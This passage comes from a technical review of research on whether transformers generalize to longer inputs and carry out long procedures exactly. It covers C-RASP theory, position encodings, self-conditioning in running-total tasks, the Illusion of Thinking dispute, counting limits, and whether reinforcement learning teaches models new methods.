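A learner that fits every possible example up to some length may still have the wrong procedure if that length is too short. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate the length needed to rule out every wrong procedure for C-RASP programs in general, even with a limit on program size. The difficulty arises with programs that count things that themselves depend on counts. These programs can encode equations in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since the 1970s that no algorithm can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution. Two programs may therefore agree on all strings up to an enormous length and then differ.

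The same paper proves a bound for transformers that, like real computers, store numbers with limited precision. The necessary length is at most exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case it is that long.

Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, used a related bound to explain an apparent counterexample to the theory. Parity has a C-RASP program if strings can contain at most 50 ones, but transformers still fail to extend it to longer strings. The upper bound on the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the permitted number of ones. It grows far more slowly for the easier task of checking that a string has more than a given number of ones, and in experiments transformers extended such tasks much better. The bound makes the failure on parity unsurprising, but it doesn't prove that so many examples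 are necessary.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) shows that a few long strings can do more than many short ones to distinguish the right procedure from wrong ones. Each task has a threshold length, below which some wrong procedures may be indistinguishable from the right one. Just above the threshold, the difference shows up in very few strings, but it becomes common with a modest increase in length. By the paper's formula, for strings over a two-letter alphabet and a threshold of 20, increasing the string length from 20 to 40 reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of more than 500,000.

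One of Henry and colleagues' tasks shows why longer training strings help. The model had to detect whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared. A random string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million, so a model trained on such strings would almost never see a complete set. In a random string of 60 letters, the chance is 78%. They tested their models on strings five times as long as the training strings and found that models trained on longer strings needed far fewer of them. They counted only models with perfect scores on the training data, so failures on longer strings were not due to a failure to learn the training data. Model size made little difference. The proofs assume an idealized learner, and their constants are too large to give practical figures, but the experiments used ordinary training.

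### Position encoding and a model with 280 parameters

Attention does not directly record each item's position in a sequence, so designers usually add a position encoding. The simplest kind gives each position its own set of learned numbers, and if training inputs stop at position 50, the numbers for position 51 are never trained. A model with this kind of encoding can still extend to longer inputs if short training examples are placed at different points in a longer window, which gives the later positions some training. Zhou and colleagues' counting model was trained this way, and Huang and colleagues' theorem covers models trained this way. Gatmiry and colleagues left the encoding out on the grounds that a model that encodes absolute position can't extend, which is too strong a claim.

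The best positional encoding depends on the task. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) proves that some programs will extend to longer inputs with no encoding, while programs that refer to nearby positions are guaranteed to extend only with absolute encodings. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) gives a way to check a combination of task and encoding before training. The method fits one attention unit to the pattern the task needs, such as looking at the previous item, and calculates a score for whether the pattern holds on longer inputs. Across 2,625 measurements of trained models, the score cleanly separated the combinations that extended from those that didn't. The score covers only solutions that rely on position, and on one task in the paper, models extended to longer inputs by matching content instead.

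A well-chosen position encoding can let a very small model execute a procedure exactly. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a transformer with 280 parameters that evaluates logical expressions such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). Its position encoding adds one for every opening bracket and subtracts one for every closing bracket, which identifies the innermost expressions. The model evaluates all of these at once and replaces each with its value, so (1 or 0) and (not 0) both become 1. It then runs again on the shorter expression, (1 and 1), and stops when no brackets remain.

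The researchers trained the model only on expressions with one or two levels of brackets, then tested it on 100 expressions at each depth from 3 to 30. It got every one right. A version with 924 parameters trained on arithmetic also made no errors, nor did one with 4,416 parameters trained on operations such as finding the largest number in a list, whose inputs were up to 41,389 tokens long. Of 30 training runs, 28 reached an exact solution. The researchers gave the same examples to a more standard transformer that also ran its layers repeatedly. With learned position encodings, it was perfect on logical expressions of depth 2 but scored 55% at depth 3, where guessing would score 50%.

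Ito and colleagues achieved this by building the method into the architecture, so people supplied the plan, as with MAKER. Training had to find only which symbols were brackets, which symbols to combine, and the value of each one-step expression. The model needs every bracket written out, and it can't do long addition, where a carry may pass through the whole number. It can do little else, but it shows that a trained neural network can execute a procedure exactly at depths absent from its training data.

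### Writing out the working

Language models can avoid some of these limits by writing down intermediate results. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those solvable in a fixed number of parallel steps regardless of input length. With written working, a suitably constructed transformer could in principle carry out any computation. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied whether a transformer can learn such working from short examples and extend it to long ones. They proved that, with standard position encodings and a fixed set of symbols, the C-RASP guarantee still covers only problems in TC⁰. Written working therefore increases what a transformer can represent without ensuring that it will learn a method that extends to longer inputs.

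Long working causes trouble because the model often has to copy material exactly and find the latest value of something that has changed many times. Kraus and colleagues solved the copying problem by giving each item a unique label, called a signpost, that the model can use to refer to it. Longer inputs need more labels, so the set of symbols has to grow. To keep track of values, their models recorded each change, such as "0 to 1", instead of only the new value. A model can then recover the current value by counting the changes in each direction, which transformers do well. Kraus and colleagues proved that a transformer using both methods can learn to carry out any computation in a way that extends to longer inputs.

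They also trained transformers with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. On parity, the models that recorded changes worked reliably at double the training length, while models with ordinary working failed. On a task that involved tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements, models with signposts alone reached 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved the results further. These figures come from the three best runs for each format, so they show what training can produce rather than its typical result. Even so, whether the same architecture learned a procedure that extends to longer inputs on the same task depended on how the training examples set out the working.

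### Seven theories on the same tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared seven theories of what transformers can do. To test length generalization, they trained small models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. For each task, they tried three model sizes, nine position encodings and five random starts, and counted the task as solved if any of these 135 models scored above 90% at every input size.

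C-RASP predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes correctly, and the next best theory predicted 10. Transformers failed to extend to longer inputs on 10 of the tasks, so predicting failure every time would also have scored 10. One of C-RASP's three misses was a lookup task, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and repeats what came after it. C-RASP has no program for this because it can count items but, unlike real attention, can't look them up by content. The other two misses were bracket-matching tasks with limited nesting, which have C-RASP programs but which transformers failed to extend to longer inputs. When nesting was unlimited and there was one type of bracket, one of the 135 models succeeded.

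C-RASP correctly predicts that the models fail on parity, but apparently for the wrong reason. It predicts failure because no suitable program exists for all lengths. But the models could not learn parity even for inputs of size 8, where there are only 256 possible strings to memorize. Their accuracy on their own training examples stayed between 50% and 59%, which suggests that training failed. A low score on long inputs therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks a procedure because its architecture can't represent one that works at every length, because training can't find it, or because a different method happened to fit the training data first.

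Results from small models don't transfer directly to large ones. Altabaa and colleagues also tested five large pretrained models without written reasoning. They handled only the simplest searches reliably, and as inputs grew they failed on some tasks that small transformers had learned, such as deciding which of two symbols is more common. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128. The seven theories describe a single pass through the network, so they can't predict how well a large model will do when it can write out its reasoning or run code.

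## Large models given a full procedure: how far they carry it out

The most direct way to measure how accurately a large model follows a procedure is to give it the whole procedure, so that any wrong answer must come from a mistake in carrying it out.

### A running total with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues built a test of this kind in September 2025. Their prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The model was thus given both the knowledge it needed, in the dictionary, and the plan, in the sequence of words. In the main experiment, the models had to reply immediately, without writing out intermediate steps or using tools.

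The team tested four Qwen3 models and three of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the smallest in each family were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, usually had the total wrong within 15 turns. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones. Size seems to make execution itself more reliable, apart from the benefits people usually credit it with, which are storing more facts and solving harder problems. This task needed no stored facts, and most of the smaller models could already do a single step.

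Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. The models could look up numbers, or add pairs of numbers, almost perfectly over many turns. Their accuracy fell slowly when they kept a running total of numbers given in the prompt, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. The main difficulty was therefore keeping a changing value correct while doing something else.

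### How earlier mistakes lead to later ones

The fall in step accuracy during the task might have been due to the growing length of the text or to the model's own mistakes in it. To tell these causes apart, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

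Even when the record of earlier turns contained no errors, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the record contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors after reading its own earlier ones. They hypothesize that this happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. The effect itself is well established for these models because the experimenters controlled the errors in the record directly.

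Larger models lost less accuracy over long tasks, but size did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record contained no mistakes, but their accuracy dropped as the record filled with them. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate after a record of wrong answers as after a record of right ones. Their reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they may have escaped self-conditioning partly by ignoring the record. Models without thinking also improved when shown only the most recent turns. Telling models to recheck the total before each addition worked less well, because the checks used up the context window and sometimes contained new errors.

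Self-conditioning may also affect agents doing more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent tests and looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake. They estimated that this pattern appeared in 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). This is much weaker evidence than the altered records, since an agent may repeat a failed action simply because it can't find a better one.

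A final experiment measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without written working, even the largest models managed no more than six. Thinking models did far more: GPT-5 (2,176), Claude Sonnet 4 (432), Grok 4 (384) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (120). By the horizon formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 9,800 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900. Newer models have replaced all four, so the counts are mainly of historical interest. The effect of thinking is more relevant to whether execution and discovery are separate capabilities. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions without written working, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100. Developers train thinking models mostly to solve hard problems, so the gain suggests that long procedures and hard problems both benefit from written reasoning.

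A list of numbers can in principle be added all at once instead of in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are thought to be harder to do in parallel. Without written working, models could not multiply even two small matrices. Thinking brought large gains, as in the earlier test.

### Wrong sums, lost places and missing answers

A model can fail a long procedure by miscalculating, losing its place or never giving an answer. Panda and colleagues distinguished these failures in their set of 55,000 arithmetic procedures. They tested 15 models without tools, ranging from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters and including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All were open models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers did not test any of the leading commercial models.

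Much of the fall in accuracy between 5-step and 95-step procedures came from missing answers and unfinished procedures rather than wrong arithmetic. The share of wrong results that contained no readable answer rose from 29% to 43%. Many models also stopped before writing out every step. The prompt may have caused some of this, because it told models both to show every step and to output only the final answer. In one example in the paper, Olmo-3-7B-Think answers 42, the number the prompt used to illustrate the format, although in another passage the same model works through the same procedure correctly and gets 8.

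Panda and colleagues then checked the intermediate values written by the ten models that usually showed their steps, all with 30 billion parameters or fewer. On average, these models completed 89% of a 5-step procedure before their first error, but only 28% of a 95-step procedure. A constant 4% chance of error at each step would produce a similar drop, from 89% to 25%. These averages therefore don't clearly show that steps become harder as a procedure gets longer, although differences among the models and tasks could hide such a change.

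Arithmetic slips were the most common first error at every length, but as the procedures got longer, the share of first errors in which a model used the wrong value, swapped two values or skipped a step rose from 23% to 36%. Making steps depend on results from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only on the latest result, lowered average accuracy across all the models by 24 percentage points. Some arithmetic slips were tiny. When the researchers accepted values within 1% of the right one, instead of 0.1%, the share of steps that the model Magistral completed before its first error rose from 52% to 85%.

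The overall scores also reflect the difficulty of the arithmetic. Repeated multiplication produced results with as many as 191 digits, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched to three decimal places. Models scored 35 percentage points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. But even on procedures where no value reached 100, accuracy fell from 60% at 5 to 15 steps to 34% at 85 to 95 steps.

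Length alone may not have been the main obstacle for the largest models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57% on the whole benchmark but 97% on 2,000 procedures that started from numbers between 0 and 1, used either addition alone or a mix of operations, and relied only on recent results. Those procedures were also up to 95 steps long. The average over 15 models is a poor guide to how far a strong model can carry out a simple procedure.

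### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about such failures began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave thinking models puzzles of increasing size, including the Towers of Hanoi, the disk-moving puzzle that MAKER later solved with 20 disks. The models solved small versions but failed almost completely on larger ones, starting at around eight disks on the Towers of Hanoi. They also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles were too hard for them, and giving them a solution strategy barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

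Critics replied that some of the failures came from the way the tests were set up. In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a complete list soon approaches the longest reply a model can give. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included these unsolvable cases and counted them as failures by the models.

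Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). On the Towers of Hanoi, they kept every reply short by asking for only a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the position reached so far. Success still fell sharply at around eight disks, which take 255 moves to solve. They made only ten attempts at each size, but the result is clear enough to show that reply length isn't the whole explanation.

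The objection about unsolvable puzzles weakened the original claim much more. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across in a boat for four, a long but routine task that can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, a much smaller puzzle that requires a careful search because very few sequences of moves work.

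The two puzzles therefore appear to test different things, since the difficult River Crossing puzzles require a plan, while the Towers of Hanoi has a standard strategy that the models know. Sinha and colleagues argue that models in the original study failed at execution, because they first followed the right plan and went wrong only after many moves. Supplying the strategy barely helped, which supports this interpretation, since a model that lacked only the plan should have improved. The stepwise test is less clear, because Gemini had to work out what to do from each new position as well as make the moves. None of the results justifies concluding that any model that fails at a long puzzle can't reason.

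### Moves that a model keeps getting wrong

Average step accuracy can hide single steps that a model usually gets wrong. Pushkin and Abbé found such steps in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles. To find the cause, they had o4-mini choose a move, carry out a given move, or do both, and took a majority vote over 32 answers each time. Doing both was about as accurate as carrying out a given move, so nearly all the failures came from writing down the new position, with its long rows of identical checkers.

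In the Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's errors came mostly from choosing the wrong move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers would make the positions easier to update, but they did not test this. Different models also had trouble with different moves. The difficulty of a step therefore depends partly on the model, and one model might get past a step that another fails.

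They call the consequence a no-recovery bottleneck. If each call covers a single move and contains nothing about earlier or later ones, a model that keeps making the same error cannot detect it. LEAD, their method of predicting several moves at a time, accepts a move at once if all the first answers agree. If the answers disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current and previous positions, and the system takes a vote on what those predictions imply for the current move.

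| Checkers of each colour (o4-mini) | One move at a time | One move with voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

The puzzle with 13 checkers of each colour takes 195 moves, and LEAD used about 7 million tokens to solve it. With the same method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. LEAD can still fail if every first answer contains the same mistake, because it then accepts the move without looking ahead. For GPT-5.2's largest puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first answers to 70 to make this less likely.

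### Counting in newer models

Dai and Fan's counting test covers much newer models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They define a model's counting capacity as the number of identical items up to which its count is exactly right more often than not.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with thinking on and off and found that the median change in counting capacity was zero, although thinking typically used 224 times as many tokens. Thinking helped more when the models had to follow four objects through a series of swaps. Of the 13 models that could do this task both with and without thinking, 12 could follow more swaps with it, by a median factor of 4.6. Dai and Fan explain the difference as they did for chains of links, saying that a model can match its written notes to distinct swaps but not to identical items.

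The wrong answers suggest that models often lose only part of the count. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers, and the last digit was usually right. Writing the answer in words made little difference, so the model had apparently lost the hundred before it wrote the final number. Small changes to the text could matter much more. Claude Sonnet 5 could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

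Several newer models were worse at counting than their predecessors. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 622 items, but Opus 4.7 reached only 156 and Opus 5 reached 132. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4 reached 208 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. Repeated tests of the same model sometimes differed by 20% to 30%, far too little to explain the fourfold drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. If the newer models are better at discovery, a single quantity that improves both abilities can't explain the change. However, counting identical items is an unusual procedure, and these results don't represent exact work in general.

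Dai and Fan also tested whether exact counting competes with other tasks. In May 2026, their paper *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* reported that GPT-5.4-mini counted less accurately while also answering questions about reasoning or code. They concluded that the two kinds of work draw on the same limited resource, which would be evidence against separate abilities. Their later experiments weakened that conclusion. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash several kinds of second task and tested each combination five times. Following a chain of links lowered Claude's counting limit by a third, but most other tasks had little effect. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini's limit by 19%, which was not clearly more than the effect of an easy task of the same length.

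### Evidence from inside models and from their written reasoning

A model can explain a procedure correctly and then fail to follow it. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4, which explained how to compare decimals but answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang argues that reciting a procedure and executing it use separate pathways in a language model, and calls the result a "computational split-brain syndrome".

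The internal evidence for this claim comes from LLaMA2-7B-chat, an old model with 7 billion parameters. Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an explanation of the method, a completed calculation such as "56 × 76 = 4256", and a sentence stating the result in words. The model represents each text as a list of numbers. The lists for explanations formed a group well apart from the lists for the other two forms.

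This is weak evidence for separate pathways. Explanations and equations use different words and symbols, so a model would probably represent them differently even if it used the same machinery to explain a procedure and to execute it. The completed sums also included their answers, so the model did not have to calculate anything. A stronger test would disable the parts of the network that seem to execute procedures and check whether the model could still explain those procedures. Zhang's broader claim that exact execution is architecturally impossible applies to models without tools or written reasoning. GPT-5's long additions therefore do not refute it, but they limit its practical importance.

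*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) sorts 410,991 sentences of written reasoning from 15 models' answers to 100 mathematics problems into eight types of activity. These include analysing a problem, exploring possible approaches, implementing a chosen approach and verifying the result. GPT-5 labelled the sentences, and its labels agreed with human labels 86% of the time on a sample of 7,067 sentences.

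Thinking models tended to analyse and explore early, implement in the middle and verify towards the end. They spent 9% to 14% of their tokens exploring and about 36% implementing, while models without thinking spent less than 3% exploring and 41% to 66% implementing. In correct solutions, exploring more often led to a check on progress or a fresh analysis. In incorrect ones, the model more often went straight from exploring to implementing, or stopped.

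The recognizable phases in the text don't establish that exploring and calculating are separate abilities. A person solving a problem also explores and then calculates, whether or not both depend on the same part of the brain. Li and colleagues measured what models wrote, which may not match the computation that produced it. The link with correct answers is a correlation, and harder problems may cause both more exploring and more mistakes.

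Dai and Fan have stronger evidence about what happens inside models because they changed the internal activity and observed the result. In six open models, they found that a simple formula could estimate the count from activity in the early layers. Beyond each model's counting limit, this early signal still rose as more items were added, though more weakly, while the signal in the last layer fell. Some information about the count therefore remained inside the model but didn't reach the answer.

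In another experiment, researchers replaced the model's internal activity at the last few items with activity from a sequence of a different length, leaving the text unchanged. In 10 of 13 cases, gpt-oss-20b then continued counting exactly from the other sequence's total. Two other models did so in fewer than half of the cases. The same kind of replacement also changed a Gemma model's answers about where swapped objects were, but less reliably. Counting and tracking objects may therefore rely on similar internal mechanisms. Both are procedures, so we can't tell from this result whether discovery uses those mechanisms too.

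### Writing a program instead

A natural objection to all these tests is that a model with tools can write a program and let a computer carry out the steps, which works for many procedures. Pushkin and Abbé cite a reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* in which the same models that had failed to list the moves wrote a program that produced the full solution. With a short program, the model has to get a few lines right instead of thousands of steps, and the computer does not become less accurate as the task grows.

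The model still has to get the data into the program correctly. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool, with no counting involved. Each copied the row perfectly up to a few hundred items and then began making errors. A program given a corrupted copy will count that copy exactly, but the result may not match the original. This problem disappears if the program can read the original file, so how accurately an agent carries out a procedure can depend on how its developers connect it to the data.

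Code also can't take over steps that require judgement. Sinha and colleagues point out that a model that hands steps to tools must still call the right tools reliably, which is itself a matter of execution. Code therefore removes most of the difficulty from arithmetic, counting and puzzles with known strategies, but helps less with a long protocol in which the model must interpret each result before taking the next step.

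## Training experiments: whether practice on known methods yields new ones

When researchers test a finished model, they can't be sure why it scored well or badly. Training experiments give more direct evidence, because researchers can train a model on one ability and then check whether the other has changed. Nearly all of these experiments train models on known methods and then test them on problems that need something new.

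### Harder cases, combined skills and new strategies

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 programs that generate mathematics problems, from arithmetic to geometry and logic puzzles. They used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen2.5 models on about 1,000 problems at a time, then tested the models on three kinds of unfamiliar problem, based on Margaret Boden's types of creativity.

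The "exploratory" test keeps the method the same and makes the problem harder. For example, a model practises counting the rectangles that the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon can form, then has to count them in a regular 12-sided shape. A model that succeeds has correctly applied a known method to a longer case, which is close to procedural fidelity and requires little exploration, despite the test's name.

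The "compositional" test combines two skills that the model has practised separately. One is finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers, such as 21,385 and 2,961 (the answer is 329). The other is finding the roots of a polynomial. The test asks for the highest common factor of two polynomials, $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$. These factorize as $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$.

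In the "transformative" test, the practised method becomes unworkable. One training problem is to count the different five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The usual method is to take each possible number of c's in turn, which gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The test problem is to count the words of length $n$ when there are $n-1$ copies of each of three letters. Here the case-by-case method is impractical, but there is a short indirect route. With unlimited letters there would be $3^n$ words, and the limit rules out only the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times, so the answer is $3^n-3$.

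Training helped most on the exploratory test. On logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began at 30% and gained 61 percentage points at the difficulty it had practised and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training helped much less on problems that combined skills. It added almost 70 points on rotating polygons, a single skill, but about 6 points or less on most combinations, and nothing on the combination of common factors and polynomial roots. Scores on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. One set of these rose by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on its simplest problems.

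A score near zero both before and after training is weak evidence that nothing changed. One transformative test, on finding the rank of a matrix (the number of its linearly independent rows), was more sensitive because the untrained model already solved 70% of the problems that needed the new strategy. Training raised the model's score on the familiar problems by 56 points and lowered its score on the problems that needed the new strategy by 30. Practice on a known method can therefore make a model worse at switching to another, though this happened in only one of the tests and in a small model that is now old.

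Some of the same researchers then ran similar tests in programming with a newer model, Qwen3-4B (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *RL Grokking Recipe*). They trained it to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving container. After training, its success rate on tests that combined two complications rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. The researchers suggest that code is easier to combine because a programmer can merge two working parts, whereas OMEGA's combined problems need new reasoning steps. The success rate again stayed near zero on problems with a qualitatively different solution, such as simulating a ball whose path repeats perfectly.

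Other studies also found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers removed from the training data every puzzle with a solution of the form A/B+C or any longer variant of it. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned to use the pattern, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports gains on several tests of combined skills, even when the only feedback was whether the final output was correct. OMEGA's poor result on combinations therefore does not hold generally, but no comparable result contradicts its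 finding on new strategies in small models.

### Outputs that are valid, varied and not memorized

Much creative work has many right answers, unlike OMEGA's problems, which have one each. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four small tasks that have many. In one, the training examples come from a hidden network of parents and children, and each example lists two children followed by the parent they share. The model has to produce new triples that are true of the network. Another task asks for triangles in a hidden network. The last two ask for scrambled lists of links that, put in order, would form a circle in one task and a line in the other.

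The score is the share of a model's outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. If $T$ is the set of outputs, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of different outputs in } T \text{ that are valid and not memorized}}{\text{number of outputs in } T}$$

Suppose a model produces 100 triples, of which 70 are valid. If 30 of those are copies of training examples and 10 of the remaining 40 are repeats, the score is 30%.

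Nagarajan and colleagues argue that ordinary training, which has a model predict one token at a time, is badly suited to such tasks. The natural way to make a triple is to choose a parent and then pick two of its children, but the parent comes last in the text. During training, the model sees both children before it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. It therefore gets no practice in choosing a parent first, and has to learn which child can follow which. A parent with 10 children has 10 links to them, but those children form 90 ordered pairs. Learning the pairs takes far more data, though it is not impossible.

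Multi-token training, the alternative to next-token training, requires the model to predict the whole output without seeing its earlier parts. It raised the scores of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model nearly fivefold on the two tasks with hidden networks. Diffusion models, which refine all the tokens of an output together, scored up to five times as high as transformers of similar size that predicted one token at a time. Small transformers gained little or nothing from multi-token training, which is harder for them to learn from.

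Most failures under ordinary training were copies of the training data. The models had learned to produce valid triples but not new ones, so a model can have the first ability without the second.

A second change was to put a string of random characters before each training example and a new one before each test prompt. Models then gave varied answers even when they always chose the most likely next token. Without the strings, Gemma scored almost zero even when it chose tokens at random in proportion to their probability. Nagarajan and colleagues don't know why the strings help, but they suggest that the strings may let the model choose one idea at the outset instead of keeping several open at every step.

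The novelty in these tasks is modest, since a new triple follows the same rule as the old ones. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and written reasoning, which most current models use.

### New solutions or more reliable ones

The best-known dispute in this area is whether reinforcement learning gives a model new solutions or makes it produce its existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

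Two invented problems show how the pass@k curves can cross. Suppose the original model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and that training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. But the trained model can never solve B, so the original model has the higher pass@k from 14 attempts onward, and it will almost certainly solve both problems within 256.

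Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On a test of school mathematics, the original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, extended the range of problems the trained model could solve. They concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the original model.

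Whether a solution is within the original model's limits depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so their argument depends on the original model finding one in a realistic number of tries. If training raised the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in ten per attempt, the original model would almost never solve it in 256 attempts. For practical purposes, the trained model would have a new ability, even though the original model could have occasionally produced the solution.

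Sun and colleagues, who also ran the bouncing-ball experiments, produced a case of this kind with Manufactoria, a game about building factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. They turned the game into a programming language that no model had seen. One family of problems asks for a factory that recognizes a given sequence of colours, and Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there was no success to reward. The researchers began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps, the model still almost never succeeded. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it eventually solved every test problem.

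This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make known solutions reliable. But the model received partial credit as it got closer to a solution, which open research problems rarely offer. The same training method also failed on a harder family of factories, where partial credit rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tried to reconcile the two camps by controlling everything a model had learned. They trained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model could reliably do, raised pass@128 on longer problems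 by up to 42%. Training on problems much too hard for the model was far less useful. On this account, sceptics found no new solutions because they tested models on material that earlier training had already covered. However, a problem with more operations is mostly a longer chain of known steps, so these gains resemble OMEGA's exploratory gains more than the discovery of a new method.

The 2026 studies also disagree. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems that a model could barely solve or not solve at all in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave it a stronger model's worked solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points on average, while ordinary reinforcement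 learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the models received worked solutions as well as practice, the study does not show that practice alone produced the new methods.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports the strongest recent result on the sceptical side. The models had to write short programs that transform grids of coloured cells, using a language with 119 basic operations. Many apparent combinations in this language have a shortcut. For example, flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as a single 180-degree rotation. Ma and Anand removed such cases and chose examples that ruled out simpler explanations.

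A version of Qwen3-8B that had practised only single operations found no correct two-step program in 512 attempts at each of 500 tasks. After reinforcement learning, its success rate within 64 attempts was at most 1%. Adding 100 worked examples of true two-step programs raised the rate to 18%, but the same number of examples with shortcuts left it below 1%. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate by about 2 percentage points at 64 attempts, with no detectable gain at 512. Practice on two-step programs barely helped with three-step ones.

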